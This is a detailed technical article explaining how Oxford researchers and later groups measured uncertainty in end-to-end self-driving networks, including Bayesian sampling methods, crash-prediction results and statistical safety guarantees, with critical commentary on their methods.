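# Uncertainty estimates for end-to-end driving networks: the Oxford studies by Michelmore, Kwiatkowska, Gal and colleagues

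## How can a network that steers a car measure its own uncertainty?

An end-to-end driving controller is a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into driving commands. The older approach splits the job among separate programs that detect lanes and vehicles, predict where the vehicles will go, and plan a path. An engineer can inspect what each program passes to the next, but an end-to-end network has no such inspection points. The network learns from recordings of people driving rather than from hand-written rules about things like lane markings. Its builders adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it converts an input into an output, until its commands resemble the human ones.

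A network that steers a car returns an angle for every image, even images unlike any in its training data, so somebody has to decide when to distrust the angle. In two papers, University of Oxford researchers looked for a warning signal in the network itself. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) tested whether uncertainty rises before a crash in a simple simulator. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019; presented at a robotics conference in 2020) defined two safety probabilities and estimated them for three kinds of Bayesian controller.

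### PilotNet

Both papers modify PilotNet, a small steering network from the chip company Nvidia. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described it under the name DAVE-2, and *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) called it PilotNet. Its precursors include ALVINN, which steered a car on public roads in 1989, and the original DAVE, a radio-controlled model car that drove about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings.

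PilotNet takes the image from one front-facing camera. A fixed first layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers pick out local patterns, and three fully connected layers combine the patterns into one number, the inverse of the turning radius. The network uses the inverse because the radius becomes infinite on a straight road. It has about 250,000 parameters. By March 2016 Nvidia's team had collected about 72 hours of driving. They trained the network to minimise the mean squared difference between its steering command and the driver's. A network trained only on good driving would slowly drift off the road, so they added artificially shifted and rotated images, labelled with the steering commands that would return the car to position within two seconds. On a typical trip in Monmouth County, New Jersey, PilotNet steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from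 one road into another. Bojarski and colleagues listed methods for verifying its robustness as future work.

End-to-end networks now drive on public roads and have grown far larger. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Tesla's driver-supervised system and puts Nvidia's current model, Alpamayo, at about 10 billion parameters, some 40,000 times as many as PilotNet. According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo also uses end-to-end AI, but keeps hand-written rules and maps because it does not think such models can guarantee safety at scale on their own.

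### Why the steering output gives no sign of doubt

If PilotNet is trained only on highway images and is then given an image of a dirt track, it still returns a steering command, and nothing in that number shows that the road is unfamiliar. Training with squared error adds another problem, because it rewards the network for predicting the average of the commands that go with similar images. In their 2020 paper, Michelmore and colleagues describe an obstacle in the middle of the road that the car could avoid equally well by steering left or right. The average of those two commands aims the car straight at the obstacle, and it is the same output the network would give for an empty straight road.

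One can instead have the network choose among steering intervals. The 2018 study built both versions, a regression network with a single numerical output and a classification network with 200 outputs, one for each quarter of a degree between −25 and +25. The classification network ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_{200}$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

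Michelmore and colleagues warn against treating the largest softmax output as the network's confidence, even though the outputs look like probabilities. The outputs come from one fixed set of weights, and training does not constrain the scores those weights produce for inputs far from the training data. The largest output can therefore be close to 1 without good reason. *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI Applications*, the first author's doctoral thesis (Falconmore, 2022), illustrates this with two classes. A single network assigns a point far from the training data to class 1 with probability 1, while an average over all plausible networks gives 0.5.

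### Bayesian networks and the posterior

A steering prediction can be uncertain because of the data or because of the network's weights. Uncertainty from the data, called aleatoric, comes from sensor noise and from drivers doing different things at the same spot, and collecting more data does not remove it. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic, arises because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but give different steering angles on a new image. More data of the right kind would narrow the choice of weights. The dirt track is a case of model uncertainty, which is mainly what the Oxford group wanted to measure.

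A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps all the plausible settings in play by giving each weight a probability distribution in place of a single value. The modeller starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights $w$ chosen before training, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Here $p(D \mid w)$ expresses how well the weights $w$ account for the recorded steering. To make a prediction for an image $x$, one averages over the posterior. In practice this means drawing $T$ settings $w_1, \dots, w_T$, running the image through each, and taking the mean:

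$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(c), \qquad p_t(c) = p(y = c \mid x, w_t)$$

The obstacle is computing $p(D)$, an integral over every possible setting of all the weights. For a non-linear network the integral has no closed formula, and with a quarter of a million weights it can't be computed by brute force. The Oxford group used three methods that produce weight samples without computing $p(D)$.

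Monte Carlo dropout (MCD) is the easiest method to add to an existing network. Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random share of the network's units to zero at each step, which helps keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Each pass of the same image then drops a different set of units, which amounts to using a different sampled network. The 2018 study ran 128 passes per image.

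Gal and Ghahramani justify MCD mathematically in the paper's appendix, where they show that a network with dropout before every weight layer is equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts probabilities on whole functions. MCD limits the shape the posterior can take. The samples are all copies of one trained network with random units switched off, and the dropout rate (0.05 in the 2018 regression network) strongly influences how widely they spread. That network also did not fully meet the theorem's condition, because it had no dropout before its first convolutional layer.

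Mean-field variational inference (VI) replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, here an independent Gaussian for each weight. An optimiser adjusts the means and variances to bring $q$ as close as it can to the posterior, with closeness defined by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This sounds circular, as nobody knows the posterior, but an identity gets round the difficulty:

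$$\log p(D) = \text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(w, D) - \log q(w)\big]$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the last term, which one can estimate, lowers the divergence by the same amount. Sampling from $q$ afterwards is quick, but independent Gaussians have one peak and no correlations, so $q$ cannot represent two separate families of good weights, or weights that work only in combination. Falconmore compares using a badly chosen shape to pushing a soft square into a round hole, which distorts the corners.

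Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is $-\log p(w \mid D)$, so that good weights lie in the valleys. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, simulates its roll for a set number of steps, accepts or rejects the end point as a sample, and repeats. It discards the early samples, which still depend on where the ball started. The unknown $p(D)$ drops out because it shifts the whole landscape up or down by a constant, and the method uses only slopes and differences in height. With an infinitely long run, the samples would follow the true posterior, but a finite run may miss some valleys. HMC also scales badly to large networks because every simulated step needs a new gradient.

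For all three methods in the 2020 paper, Michelmore and colleagues put distributions only on the later layers and kept the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer fixed. For VI and HMC, they took the fixed layers from the network they had trained with dropout. HMC's exactness therefore applies only to a small network that takes already learned visual features as input. If those features are unreliable in heavy rain, for example, the posterior still covers only uncertainty about how the later layers should use them.

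### Four measures of uncertainty

Once the $T$ outputs exist, something has to reduce them to one number. For the regression network, with $\hat y_t$ the angle from pass $t$, the 2018 study uses the predictive variance:

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t^{\,2} - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t\Big)^2$$

The last two terms are the ordinary variance of the $T$ angles. The constant $\tau$ is the assumed precision of the data, so $\tau^{-1}$ represents noise. Michelmore and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.00328, which makes the noise term about 305 for every image. The uncertainty estimate therefore varies between images only with the spread between passes, and does not account for some images being noisier than others.

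The classification network allows three measures. The variation ratio takes the top class from each pass, counts how often the commonest one occurs, $f$, and reports the share of passes that chose something else:

$$v = 1 - \frac{f}{T}$$

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged probabilities spread over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_c \bar p(c) \log \bar p(c)$$

Mutual information subtracts from this the average entropy of the individual passes:

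$$I = H - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \Big(-\sum_c p_t(c) \log p_t(c)\Big)$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) describes entropy as the total uncertainty, the subtracted term as the part due to noise in the data, and the remainder as the disagreement between passes. This remainder, the mutual information, is therefore meant to measure model uncertainty. It was also the measure that best predicted crashes in the 2018 study.

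The obstacle in the road shows the difference. Let there be only two classes, left and right, and use natural logarithms.

| Output of the passes (left, right) | Average | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Every pass (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 |

When every pass gives (0.5, 0.5), the entropy of the average is $-2 \times 0.5 \ln 0.5 = 0.693$, the highest value possible with two classes. Each pass has the same entropy, so subtracting the passes' average entropy leaves a mutual information of 0. All the sampled networks predict that drivers go either way here, and more recordings would only confirm it. When half the passes predict left with certainty, (1, 0), and half predict right, (0, 1), the average and its entropy do not change, but each pass has an entropy of 0, so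 mutual information is 0.693. The uncertainty is now about the weights, and more recordings of obstacles might resolve it. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) makes the same comparison with three classes. Entropy is 1.09 in both cases, while mutual information is 0 in the first and 1.09 in the second.

The variation ratio is 0.5 when the passes split evenly between two classes. When every pass is itself a tie between the two, the ratio depends on how the software breaks ties and can be as low as 0.

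For a car, both situations call for a warning, but mutual information would detect only the disagreement between weights. Like entropy and the variation ratio, it also ignores the order of the steering intervals. If half the passes predict 1 degree and half predict 1.25, mutual information is 0.693, the same as for a split between hard left and hard right. Predictive variance, though crude, would distinguish these cases. The choice of measure matters less in some other settings. On the genomics data, the standard deviation across dropout passes and mutual information ranked the test samples almost identically, with a rank correlation between 0.85 and 0.98.

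### Who did the work

Yarin Gal brought the dropout method, which he developed with Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge and published at a machine learning conference in 2016. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford works on verification, which means trying to prove or statistically check that a system meets a specification. Four of the 2020 driving paper's six authors (Luca Cardelli, Kwiatkowska, Luca Laurenti and Matthew Wicker) had already written together on statistical guarantees for the robustness of Bayesian networks, and the paper cites that work as an inspiration for its own guarantees.

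Rhiannon Michelmore, the first author of both papers, wrote a thesis under Kwiatkowska's supervision and published it under the name Falconmore. In the thesis, Falconmore reports jointly devising the 2020 paper's framework and two safety definitions, programming the framework, performing all the experiments and writing most of the text. The thesis does not say who did what for the 2018 paper.

The earlier paper came out as a preprint in November 2018. No journal or conference version seems to have followed, and Gal's research group still lists it as "In submission". The later paper passed peer review. According to Oxford's repository, the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) accepted it on 31 January 2020, and IEEE published it that September.

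The thesis and the 2020 paper differ on funding. The thesis acknowledges partial support from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a Balliol College scholarship and FUN2MODEL, a European Research Council project that Kwiatkowska leads. FUN2MODEL fits the subject closely. Its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes plans for new verification techniques for decisions based on machine learning, which are expected to require "a fundamental shift towards Bayesian methods". A footnote in the 2020 paper, however, states that no organisation supported the work. The same sentence is the sample text in a standard template for IEEE conference papers, so it may be a leftover.

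## Does uncertainty rise before a crash?

Michelmore and colleagues studied this question in the Udacity simulator, a free program in which a car drives round a closed track. They used 24,496 images from the car's front centre camera. Udacity's own dataset provided 8,037 of these, and the team recorded the rest at about 15 mph. They set aside a random 20% for testing, then mirrored each image and reversed the sign of its steering angle to get more data.

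Neither of the team's two PilotNet variants drove well. The regression network crashed about twice a lap and steered jerkily. The classification network crashed between zero and one times a lap and steered a little more smoothly. It picked the correct steering interval for only 67% of the images, but many of its mistakes were just a few intervals off. The crashes were useful because the team wanted to test whether uncertainty could predict them.

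An ordinary desktop PC kept up with the simulator's six frames a second, even with 128 dropout passes per image. At 15 mph the car travels about 1.1 metres between frames and 20 metres in three seconds.

### Unsafe steering angles

The team first checked whether uncertainty was higher when the predicted angle was visibly wrong. They took 200 random images from the test set, and a program drew the network's steering angle on each as a straight line covering roughly three seconds of travel. A person marked the angle safe if the line ended on the road. This is a rough criterion, because a car that gets a new image six times a second can correct its steering long before it reaches the end of the line. The team also briefly tried a curved line.

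Using uncertainty as an alarm requires a threshold. A low threshold catches most of the unsafe images but also flags many safe ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unsafe images caught (the true positive rate) against the share of safe images flagged (the false positive rate) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a score that separates the two groups perfectly gives 1.

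Predictive variance from the regression network had an AUC of 0.64, and mutual information from the classification network had one of 0.77. Michelmore and colleagues considered missed dangers worse than false alarms, so they chose a mutual information threshold of 0.612, which flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones. For the variation ratio they chose 0.75, so the alarm goes off when fewer than a quarter of the passes agree on the most common interval. The disagreement can still be small, since the other passes may have picked an adjacent interval.

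The two AUC values come from different networks that made different steering errors, so mutual information's clear lead could reflect the networks as much as the measures. A cleaner comparison would have used the variance of the steering angles from the classification network's 128 passes. The constant noise term in the variance formula can't explain the gap, because it doesn't change how the scores rank the images, and an ROC curve depends only on that ranking.

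The sample of 200 images was also small. The paper does not give the number of unsafe images, but if they made up a quarter of the sample, the usual 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.55 to 0.73 for variance and 0.69 to 0.85 for mutual information. The images were probably also easy, because neighbouring frames of a drive look almost alike, so a random split puts near-copies of the training images into the test set.

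### The seconds before a crash

To test whether uncertainty could predict crashes, the team let the car drive until it crashed and then looked up the uncertainty from one to six seconds earlier. They did the same for moments of normal driving and drew ROC curves for the different lead times, pooling readings from a quarter of a second either side. A lead time of three seconds worked best. Mutual information exceeded a threshold of 0.501 in 73% of the readings from before a crash and 28% of those from normal driving.

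The paper gives details for the first five crashes:

| Crash | First reading above the threshold (seconds before impact) | Clearest peak (seconds before impact) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Michelmore and colleagues suggest that three seconds between peak and crash could be enough time to act. But a system can recognise a peak only after the uncertainty has fallen again, and any fluctuating signal has a highest point in the seconds before a crash. The paper does not report how often uncertainty peaked at the same height without a crash. The first threshold crossings are also hard to interpret. If 28% of normal readings exceed the threshold, then at six readings a second the alarm will go off often in ordinary driving, and a crossing seven seconds before impact may be unrelated to the crash.

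The 73% and 28% are probably optimistic, because the team appear to have chosen the threshold and the three-second lead time on the same data they used to score them. They also don't state how many crashes those data contained.

Bends may also explain the rise. Earlier the same year, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, trained a similar dropout network on more than seven hours of real driving in a Toyota Prius. Variance rose on tight turns, which were scarce in the training data. They proposed using the variance to give the human driver a larger share of the steering, and did not try to predict crashes. If the simulated car mostly crashed on bends, its high uncertainty may have come from the bend itself, whether or not the car was about to leave the road. Comparing each crash with safe passes through the same bend would test this,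 but the 2018 Oxford paper describes no such comparison.

### How many alarms would be true?

A false positive rate of 28% may seem tolerable until one counts how many moments of driving end without a crash. Suppose that 1 moment in 100 comes three seconds before one. Of 10,000 moments, 100 precede a crash and 9,900 do not. The alarm goes off in 73 of the 100 and in 28% of the 9,900, which is 2,772. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

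$$\frac{73}{73 + 2772} \approx 2.6\%$$

or about 1 in 39. For half the alarms to be true, with 73% of the dangerous moments still caught, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.7%.

Even 1 in 100 makes the alarm look too reliable. If a moment lasts half a second, like the pooled readings in the study, that rate means a crash every 50 seconds. At one crash an hour, only about 1 alarm in 2,800 would be true. How much this matters depends on what the alarm does. A car could slow down slightly each time with little disruption, but a driver who has to take the wheel dozens of times for nothing will soon stop paying attention.

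### Later tests on lane-keeping networks

Michelmore and colleagues planned to try higher speeds and more network designs, and thought real data would be interesting. Other groups have since done much of this. The closest follow-up is *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* by Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024). They studied 265 failures in which the car left the track, using the same simulator and Nvidia's DAVE-2 network at 30 mph. The recordings came from earlier work. Some show extreme conditions such as snow at night, others milder rain, fog and snow, and the rest sunny drives by networks that researchers had deliberately given faults.

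Grewal and colleagues compared MCD with deep ensembles. A deep ensemble is a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights, and the variance of their steering angles is the uncertainty score. To set alarm thresholds without using the failures, the team fitted a probability distribution to the scores from uneventful sunny driving and chose a threshold that only a small share of normal scores, such as 1%, should exceed. They tried five such shares and reported the best for each method, so the thresholds were still partly tuned.

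The table gives averages over the three groups of recordings. Precision is the share of alarms that were true, and recall is the share of failures caught.

| Time before failure | MCD, 32 passes (precision / recall) | Ensemble of 5 (precision / recall) | Ensemble of 50 (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 39% / 98% | 81% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 seconds | 38% / 95% | 81% / 97% | 100% / 99% |
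| 3 seconds | 34% / 83% | 71% / 84% | 89% / 84% |

Raising the number of dropout passes from 32 to 128 did not help. The ensemble of five was also faster, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 13.6 for 32 passes. The team used SelfOracle as a baseline, a monitor that measures how much a new image differs from the training images. The ensembles clearly outperformed it, while Monte Carlo dropout showed no statistically significant difference from it.

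These figures are far better than the 2018 ones, but the test was easier in one respect. Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only on sunny drives by a healthy network. An alarm in the snow long before anything went wrong was not penalized, so a simple detector of bad weather would have scored well. Failures were also common in the test data, which raises precision. The team retrained their own networks to score the old recordings, so the network that measured the uncertainty was apparently not the one that had driven off the track.

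The best evidence that uncertainty rises before a crash comes from the tests in milder weather. MCD caught 100% of failures in the last second, 86% two seconds ahead and 63% three seconds ahead, and the ensemble of five caught 100%, 97% and 70%. The weather did not change in those seconds, so something about the approaching failure probably raised the scores. In the extreme conditions, the ensembles caught 100% of failures at every lead time, as one would expect if darkness and snow alone were enough to trigger them.

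A test with a 1:16-scale physical car also went fairly well. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) followed the 2018 guidelines for MCD on the car and a simulated copy of it. They took 86 test set-ups in which a network had completed the simulated track despite disturbed camera images, and repeated them on the real track. The car failed in 25. Uncertainty in the simulator had been above the median in 21 of those 25 (84% caught) and in 21 of the 61 that succeeded (34% false alarms). This predicts which runs will fail, but not when. Uncertainty was also generally higher on the physical car, so a threshold from the simulator would not carry over to it.

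### Networks that drive in traffic

All of these crash tests took place on empty tracks, where failing means leaving the road. For networks that have to deal with other road users, recent studies weaken the 2018 finding.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested MCD on UniAD, a network that plans a path for the next three seconds. On recordings from real streets, they counted a plan as a collision if it brought the car within a metre of another road user, which happened about 8% of the time. The spread of the path's end point across dropout passes had an AUC of 0.64, the same as the regression variance in 2018. In a simulator of dangerous encounters, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The same kind of spread across deep ensembles reached 0.60 for UniAD and 0.63 for another planner. This was a fairly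 minimal version of MCD, with dropout in one part of the network and four passes, but using ten passes raised the AUC on real streets only to 0.67.

Xiong and colleagues also trained a small separate network to predict collisions from UniAD's internal data and its forecasts of other road users' positions. This network's AUC was 0.90 on the real recordings and 0.87 in the simulator, so UniAD did contain information about the danger, even though the spread of its plans barely reflected it. Spread can be a poor guide to danger because sampled plans can differ widely on an empty road where any speed would do, or agree on a path through a vehicle that the planner has failed to detect. Across the four planners in the study, between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an undetected object.

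Uncertainty did somewhat better in *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025), which tested a planner that scores thousands of candidate paths. The study measured entropy, meaning how evenly the scores spread over five steering directions. This entropy comes from a single network's output, so it does not isolate model uncertainty. The planner failed outright on 15.6% of the test frames. The entropy measure flagged 62.8% of these failures and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly. These figures imply that it also flagged about 24% of the good frames, and that about a third of the flagged frames were failures.

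When Sima and colleagues replaced the plan with a cautious one after each alarm, the safety scores improved, but the score for progress along the route fell from 86.5 to 8.2. Stopping for every alarm clearly reduces progress, but it's hard to see how alarms on roughly 30% of frames could have reduced it that much, so the thresholds or the scoring may have differed between the two experiments.

In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) tested a planner that sampled 128 paths at each step in a simulated town and braked when the paths differed too much in speed. On one set of routes, collisions with vehicles fell from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the overall driving score did not improve because the car ran out of time more often. On an easier set, the driving score rose by 1.7%.

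Some newer monitors learn to predict collisions directly instead of relying on uncertainty. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes one for Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Its median warning time is 2.8 to 4.2 seconds, similar to the best lead time in 2018, and the paper reports its performance at a 5% false positive rate. But if 1 moment in 100 precedes a crash, only about 17% of alarms would be correct, even if the monitor caught every crash. Xiong and colleagues found the same difficulty when they measured false alarms by driving time. Their best monitor caught 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds.

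## What do the statistical guarantees guarantee?

The 2018 study measured how often uncertainty was high before the crashes it recorded, and gave no margin of error. In the 2020 paper, Michelmore and colleagues aimed to estimate two probabilities to an accuracy chosen in advance. The first, probabilistic safety, is the chance that a controller keeps the car safe through a given stretch of driving. The second, real-time decision confidence, is the share of the posterior that is consistent with the steering command for the current image.

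### The car as a random process

The framework divides time into steps. At step $k$, the state $x_k$ contains the position, velocity and acceleration of the car and of every other vehicle, pedestrian and obstacle. The controller receives an observation $o$ rather than the state itself, and returns an action $u$. In the experiments, $o$ was one greyscale image of 64 by 48 pixels from a front camera, and $u$ was a steering angle. The state then changes to $x_{k+1}$, partly at random, because traffic, weather and sensor noise vary.

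The control strategy $\pi$ is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same command. It is also memoryless, so the controller can't compare successive images to work out whether the vehicle ahead is moving. A path $\omega$ is the record of states and actions from one run.

The method needs only a simulator that can produce as many runs as the tester wants, along with images that the controller can use. It doesn't require equations for the traffic or the camera. Michelmore and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, but the method would work with any other.

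### Probabilistic safety

The tester chooses a safe set $X$, such as all the states in which the car is inside its lane, and a time limit $T$. Probabilistic safety is then

$$\eta_1 = P\big(\omega(k) \in X \text{ for every } k \in [0,T] \mid \pi\big)$$

A single step outside $X$ makes the whole run unsafe. If $\eta_1$ is at least some required level $\delta$, the controller is "$\delta$-safe".

This definition does not involve the posterior, so one could test an ordinary PilotNet with fixed weights, or a person driving the simulated car, in the same way. It also leaves out progress, so a car that starts in its lane and never moves counts as perfectly safe.

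### Real-time decision confidence

Let $f^w(o_k)$ be the command that a network with weights $w$ gives for the current image, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference in steering that still counts as agreement. Decision confidence is

$$\eta_2 = P\big(|f^w(o_k) - \pi(o_k)| \le \epsilon\big)$$

where the probability comes from drawing $w$ from the posterior.

Michelmore and colleagues motivate this with their example of the obstacle in the road. Suppose half the sampled networks steer 20 degrees left, half steer 20 degrees right, and the controller takes the average, which is straight ahead. With $\epsilon$ set to 5 degrees, none of the sampled networks agrees with that command, so $\eta_2$ is 0, which reveals the mistake. The controllers in the experiments chose the most likely steering interval instead of the average, so they would have steered left or right with an $\eta_2$ of about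 0.5. That is still low enough to trigger a warning in the system the team tested.

The example only works if the sampled networks disagree. If squared-error training has pushed them all towards the average, they all steer at the obstacle, and decision confidence is close to 1. Classification doesn't fully solve this. If every sampled network gives left 51% and right 49%, and only its top choice counts, they all choose left and $\eta_2$ is again 1. Mutual information also misses uncertainty that all the networks share, but decision confidence does account for the size of a disagreement, through $\epsilon$.

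### How many samples are enough?

Both probabilities can be estimated by counting, because every sample gives a yes or a no. A simulated run either stays in the safe set or leaves it, and a sampled network's command is either within $\epsilon$ of the chosen one or not. The estimate $\hat\eta$ is the number of yeses divided by the number of samples $n$, just as one would estimate the bias of a coin from repeated tosses. For independent samples, a standard inequality limits the chance of a large error:

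$$P\big(|\hat\eta - \eta| > \theta\big) \le 2e^{-2n\theta^2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the error margin. To keep the chance of a larger error to at most $\gamma$, one sets the right-hand side equal to $\gamma$ and solves for $n$:

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

| Error margin $\theta$ | Failure probability $\gamma$ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.075 | 292 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
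| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs, $n$, but lowering the failure probability, $\gamma$, adds relatively few because $\gamma$ appears inside a logarithm. The size of the network and the complexity of the traffic don't affect $n$. The tester knows $n$ before starting and can therefore split the runs among several computers.

Falconmore gives a much lower figure in the thesis for the last row of the table, stating that an error bound of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.99 require 3,516 samples. That is what the formula yields if one enters 0.99 for $\gamma$:

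$$\frac{\ln(2/0.99)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 3516$$

But $\gamma$ is the probability that the estimate is off by more than the margin, so 99% confidence means $\gamma = 0.01$ and requires about seven and a half times as many samples. The terminology probably caused the mistake. The thesis and the 2020 paper both call $\gamma$ the "confidence". So do Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), although they add that it is the probability of a false estimate. With 3,516 samples, the formula supports a margin of about 0.027 at 99% confidence. Falconmore used the figure to illustrate that small computers in cars might be too slow to take so many samples in real time, and the correct number makes that problem considerably worse.

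The thesis also describes 273 simulated runs of a turn, with a margin of 7.5%. This makes $\gamma$ equal to $2e^{-2 \times 273 \times 0.075^2}$, or about 0.093, so the confidence is about 91%. For the main safety scores, Michelmore and colleagues report margins of 0.05 but neither $\gamma$ nor the number of runs. Readers need one of these to work out the confidence level. A margin of 0.05 holds with 95% confidence after 738 runs, but with only 49% after 273.

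### What a safety score covers

A safety score applies to one controller in one scenario, up to one time limit, and depends on the mix of conditions in the runs. The dropout controller scored 0.87 on a roundabout before the team counted rainy runs and 0.58 afterwards. Both figures are valid estimates, but of different probabilities. The margin of error for a pooled score is also too narrow for each kind of weather alone. If 738 runs are split equally among three kinds of weather, each kind has 246 runs and a margin of about 0.087 at 95% confidence.

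With an estimate of 1.00 and a margin of 0.05, the car could still fail in 1 run out of 20. At that rate, if failures are independent, it would get through ten such manoeuvres in a row only about 60% of the time. With the same margin, a tester can certify a controller as 0.90-safe only if the estimate is at least 0.95.

The formula gives a needlessly loose bound for near-perfect controllers, however, because it has to hold for every value of $\eta$, including 0.5, where estimates vary most. If a controller fails with probability $q$ on each run, it completes 738 runs without a failure with probability $(1-q)^{738}$, which drops to 5% when $q$ is about 0.4%. A perfect score over 738 runs would therefore be good evidence that the controller fails less than once in 250 runs, a much stronger result than 1 in 20.

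The difference grows for rarer failures. At 95% confidence, showing that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, while the formula requires 1.8 million runs for a margin of 0.001. A real car would have to do far better than 1 in 1,000 on an ordinary roundabout, and showing each further tenfold improvement takes ten times as many runs without a failure. Falconmore reports that a test on the scale of the roundabout experiment took about an hour and a half on one desktop graphics processor.

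### What decision confidence covers

For decision confidence, the formula bounds the error in the estimate of how much of the posterior agrees with the command, not the chance that the command is wrong. If all the sampled networks make the same error on a wet road, $\eta_2$ is 1, and taking more samples only makes that estimate more precise.

The posterior is an approximation, and different approximations can give different values of $\eta_2$ for the same image. Earlier work by Cardelli and colleagues shows how large such differences can be. On handwritten digits, they estimated the share of sampled networks whose output stayed nearly constant under small changes to an image. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, this share varied gradually as larger changes were allowed. With Monte Carlo dropout, it jumped from almost 1 to almost 0, as it would for a single network. The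 three methods had similar accuracy, and the team suspected that dropout was underestimating the uncertainty. The sampling guarantee held for all three, because it covers only how accurately the share is estimated for the posterior being used.

The formula also assumes independent samples, and successive samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are not independent. Drawing at random from a stored set of these samples avoids the problem, but the guarantee then applies to that finite set.

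Finally, the guarantee holds for one image at a time. At ten images a second and $\gamma = 0.05$, it allows an average of one estimate every two seconds to miss by more than the margin. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.05/600, for the 600 images in a minute, keeps the chance of any such miss in that minute to at most 5%. With a margin of 0.05, this raises the number of samples per image from 738 to 2,018. The 128 passes per image of the 2018 study would give a margin of 0.12 at 95% confidence, even for a single image. That margin is too wide for the 2020 warning system, whose two thresholds for $\eta_2$ are 0.1 apart.

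### Guarantees about worst cases

The driving framework adapts the sampling method of Cardelli and colleagues, but their yes-or-no check was harder. For each sampled set of weights, they checked whether any image in a whole region, such as all small alterations of one picture, changed the network's output by more than a set amount. For some tests they used a verification algorithm that covers every point in the region, whereas a simulated drive covers only the conditions that occur in it.

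They also needed fewer samples. After each one, the program calculated a provisional range for the probability and used Pascal Massart's tighter bounds to check whether it could stop. With $\theta$ and $\gamma$ both 0.075, this cut the requirement from 292 samples to 171 when the range lay below 0.1, and to 181 when it lay above 0.9. The same procedure would have suited the near-perfect driving controllers. Michelmore and colleagues mention it, but preferred a sample size they could fix in advance.

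Complete verification was limited to small problems. It was run on a network with 512 hidden units that distinguished ones from sevens, and it varied only a small part of each image. For a network with about 4.3 million weights that distinguished two classes of traffic sign, the team searched for damaging alterations with known attack methods, which can miss alterations that exist.

Some of the same researchers later obtained guarantees over many time steps. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) calculated a lower bound on the probability that a vehicle reaches a goal without entering an unsafe area, so avoiding danger by staying still is not enough. Here, though, the Bayesian network predicts the vehicle's next state from its current state and action. A separate controller chooses the actions, and it receives the state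 directly instead of camera images.

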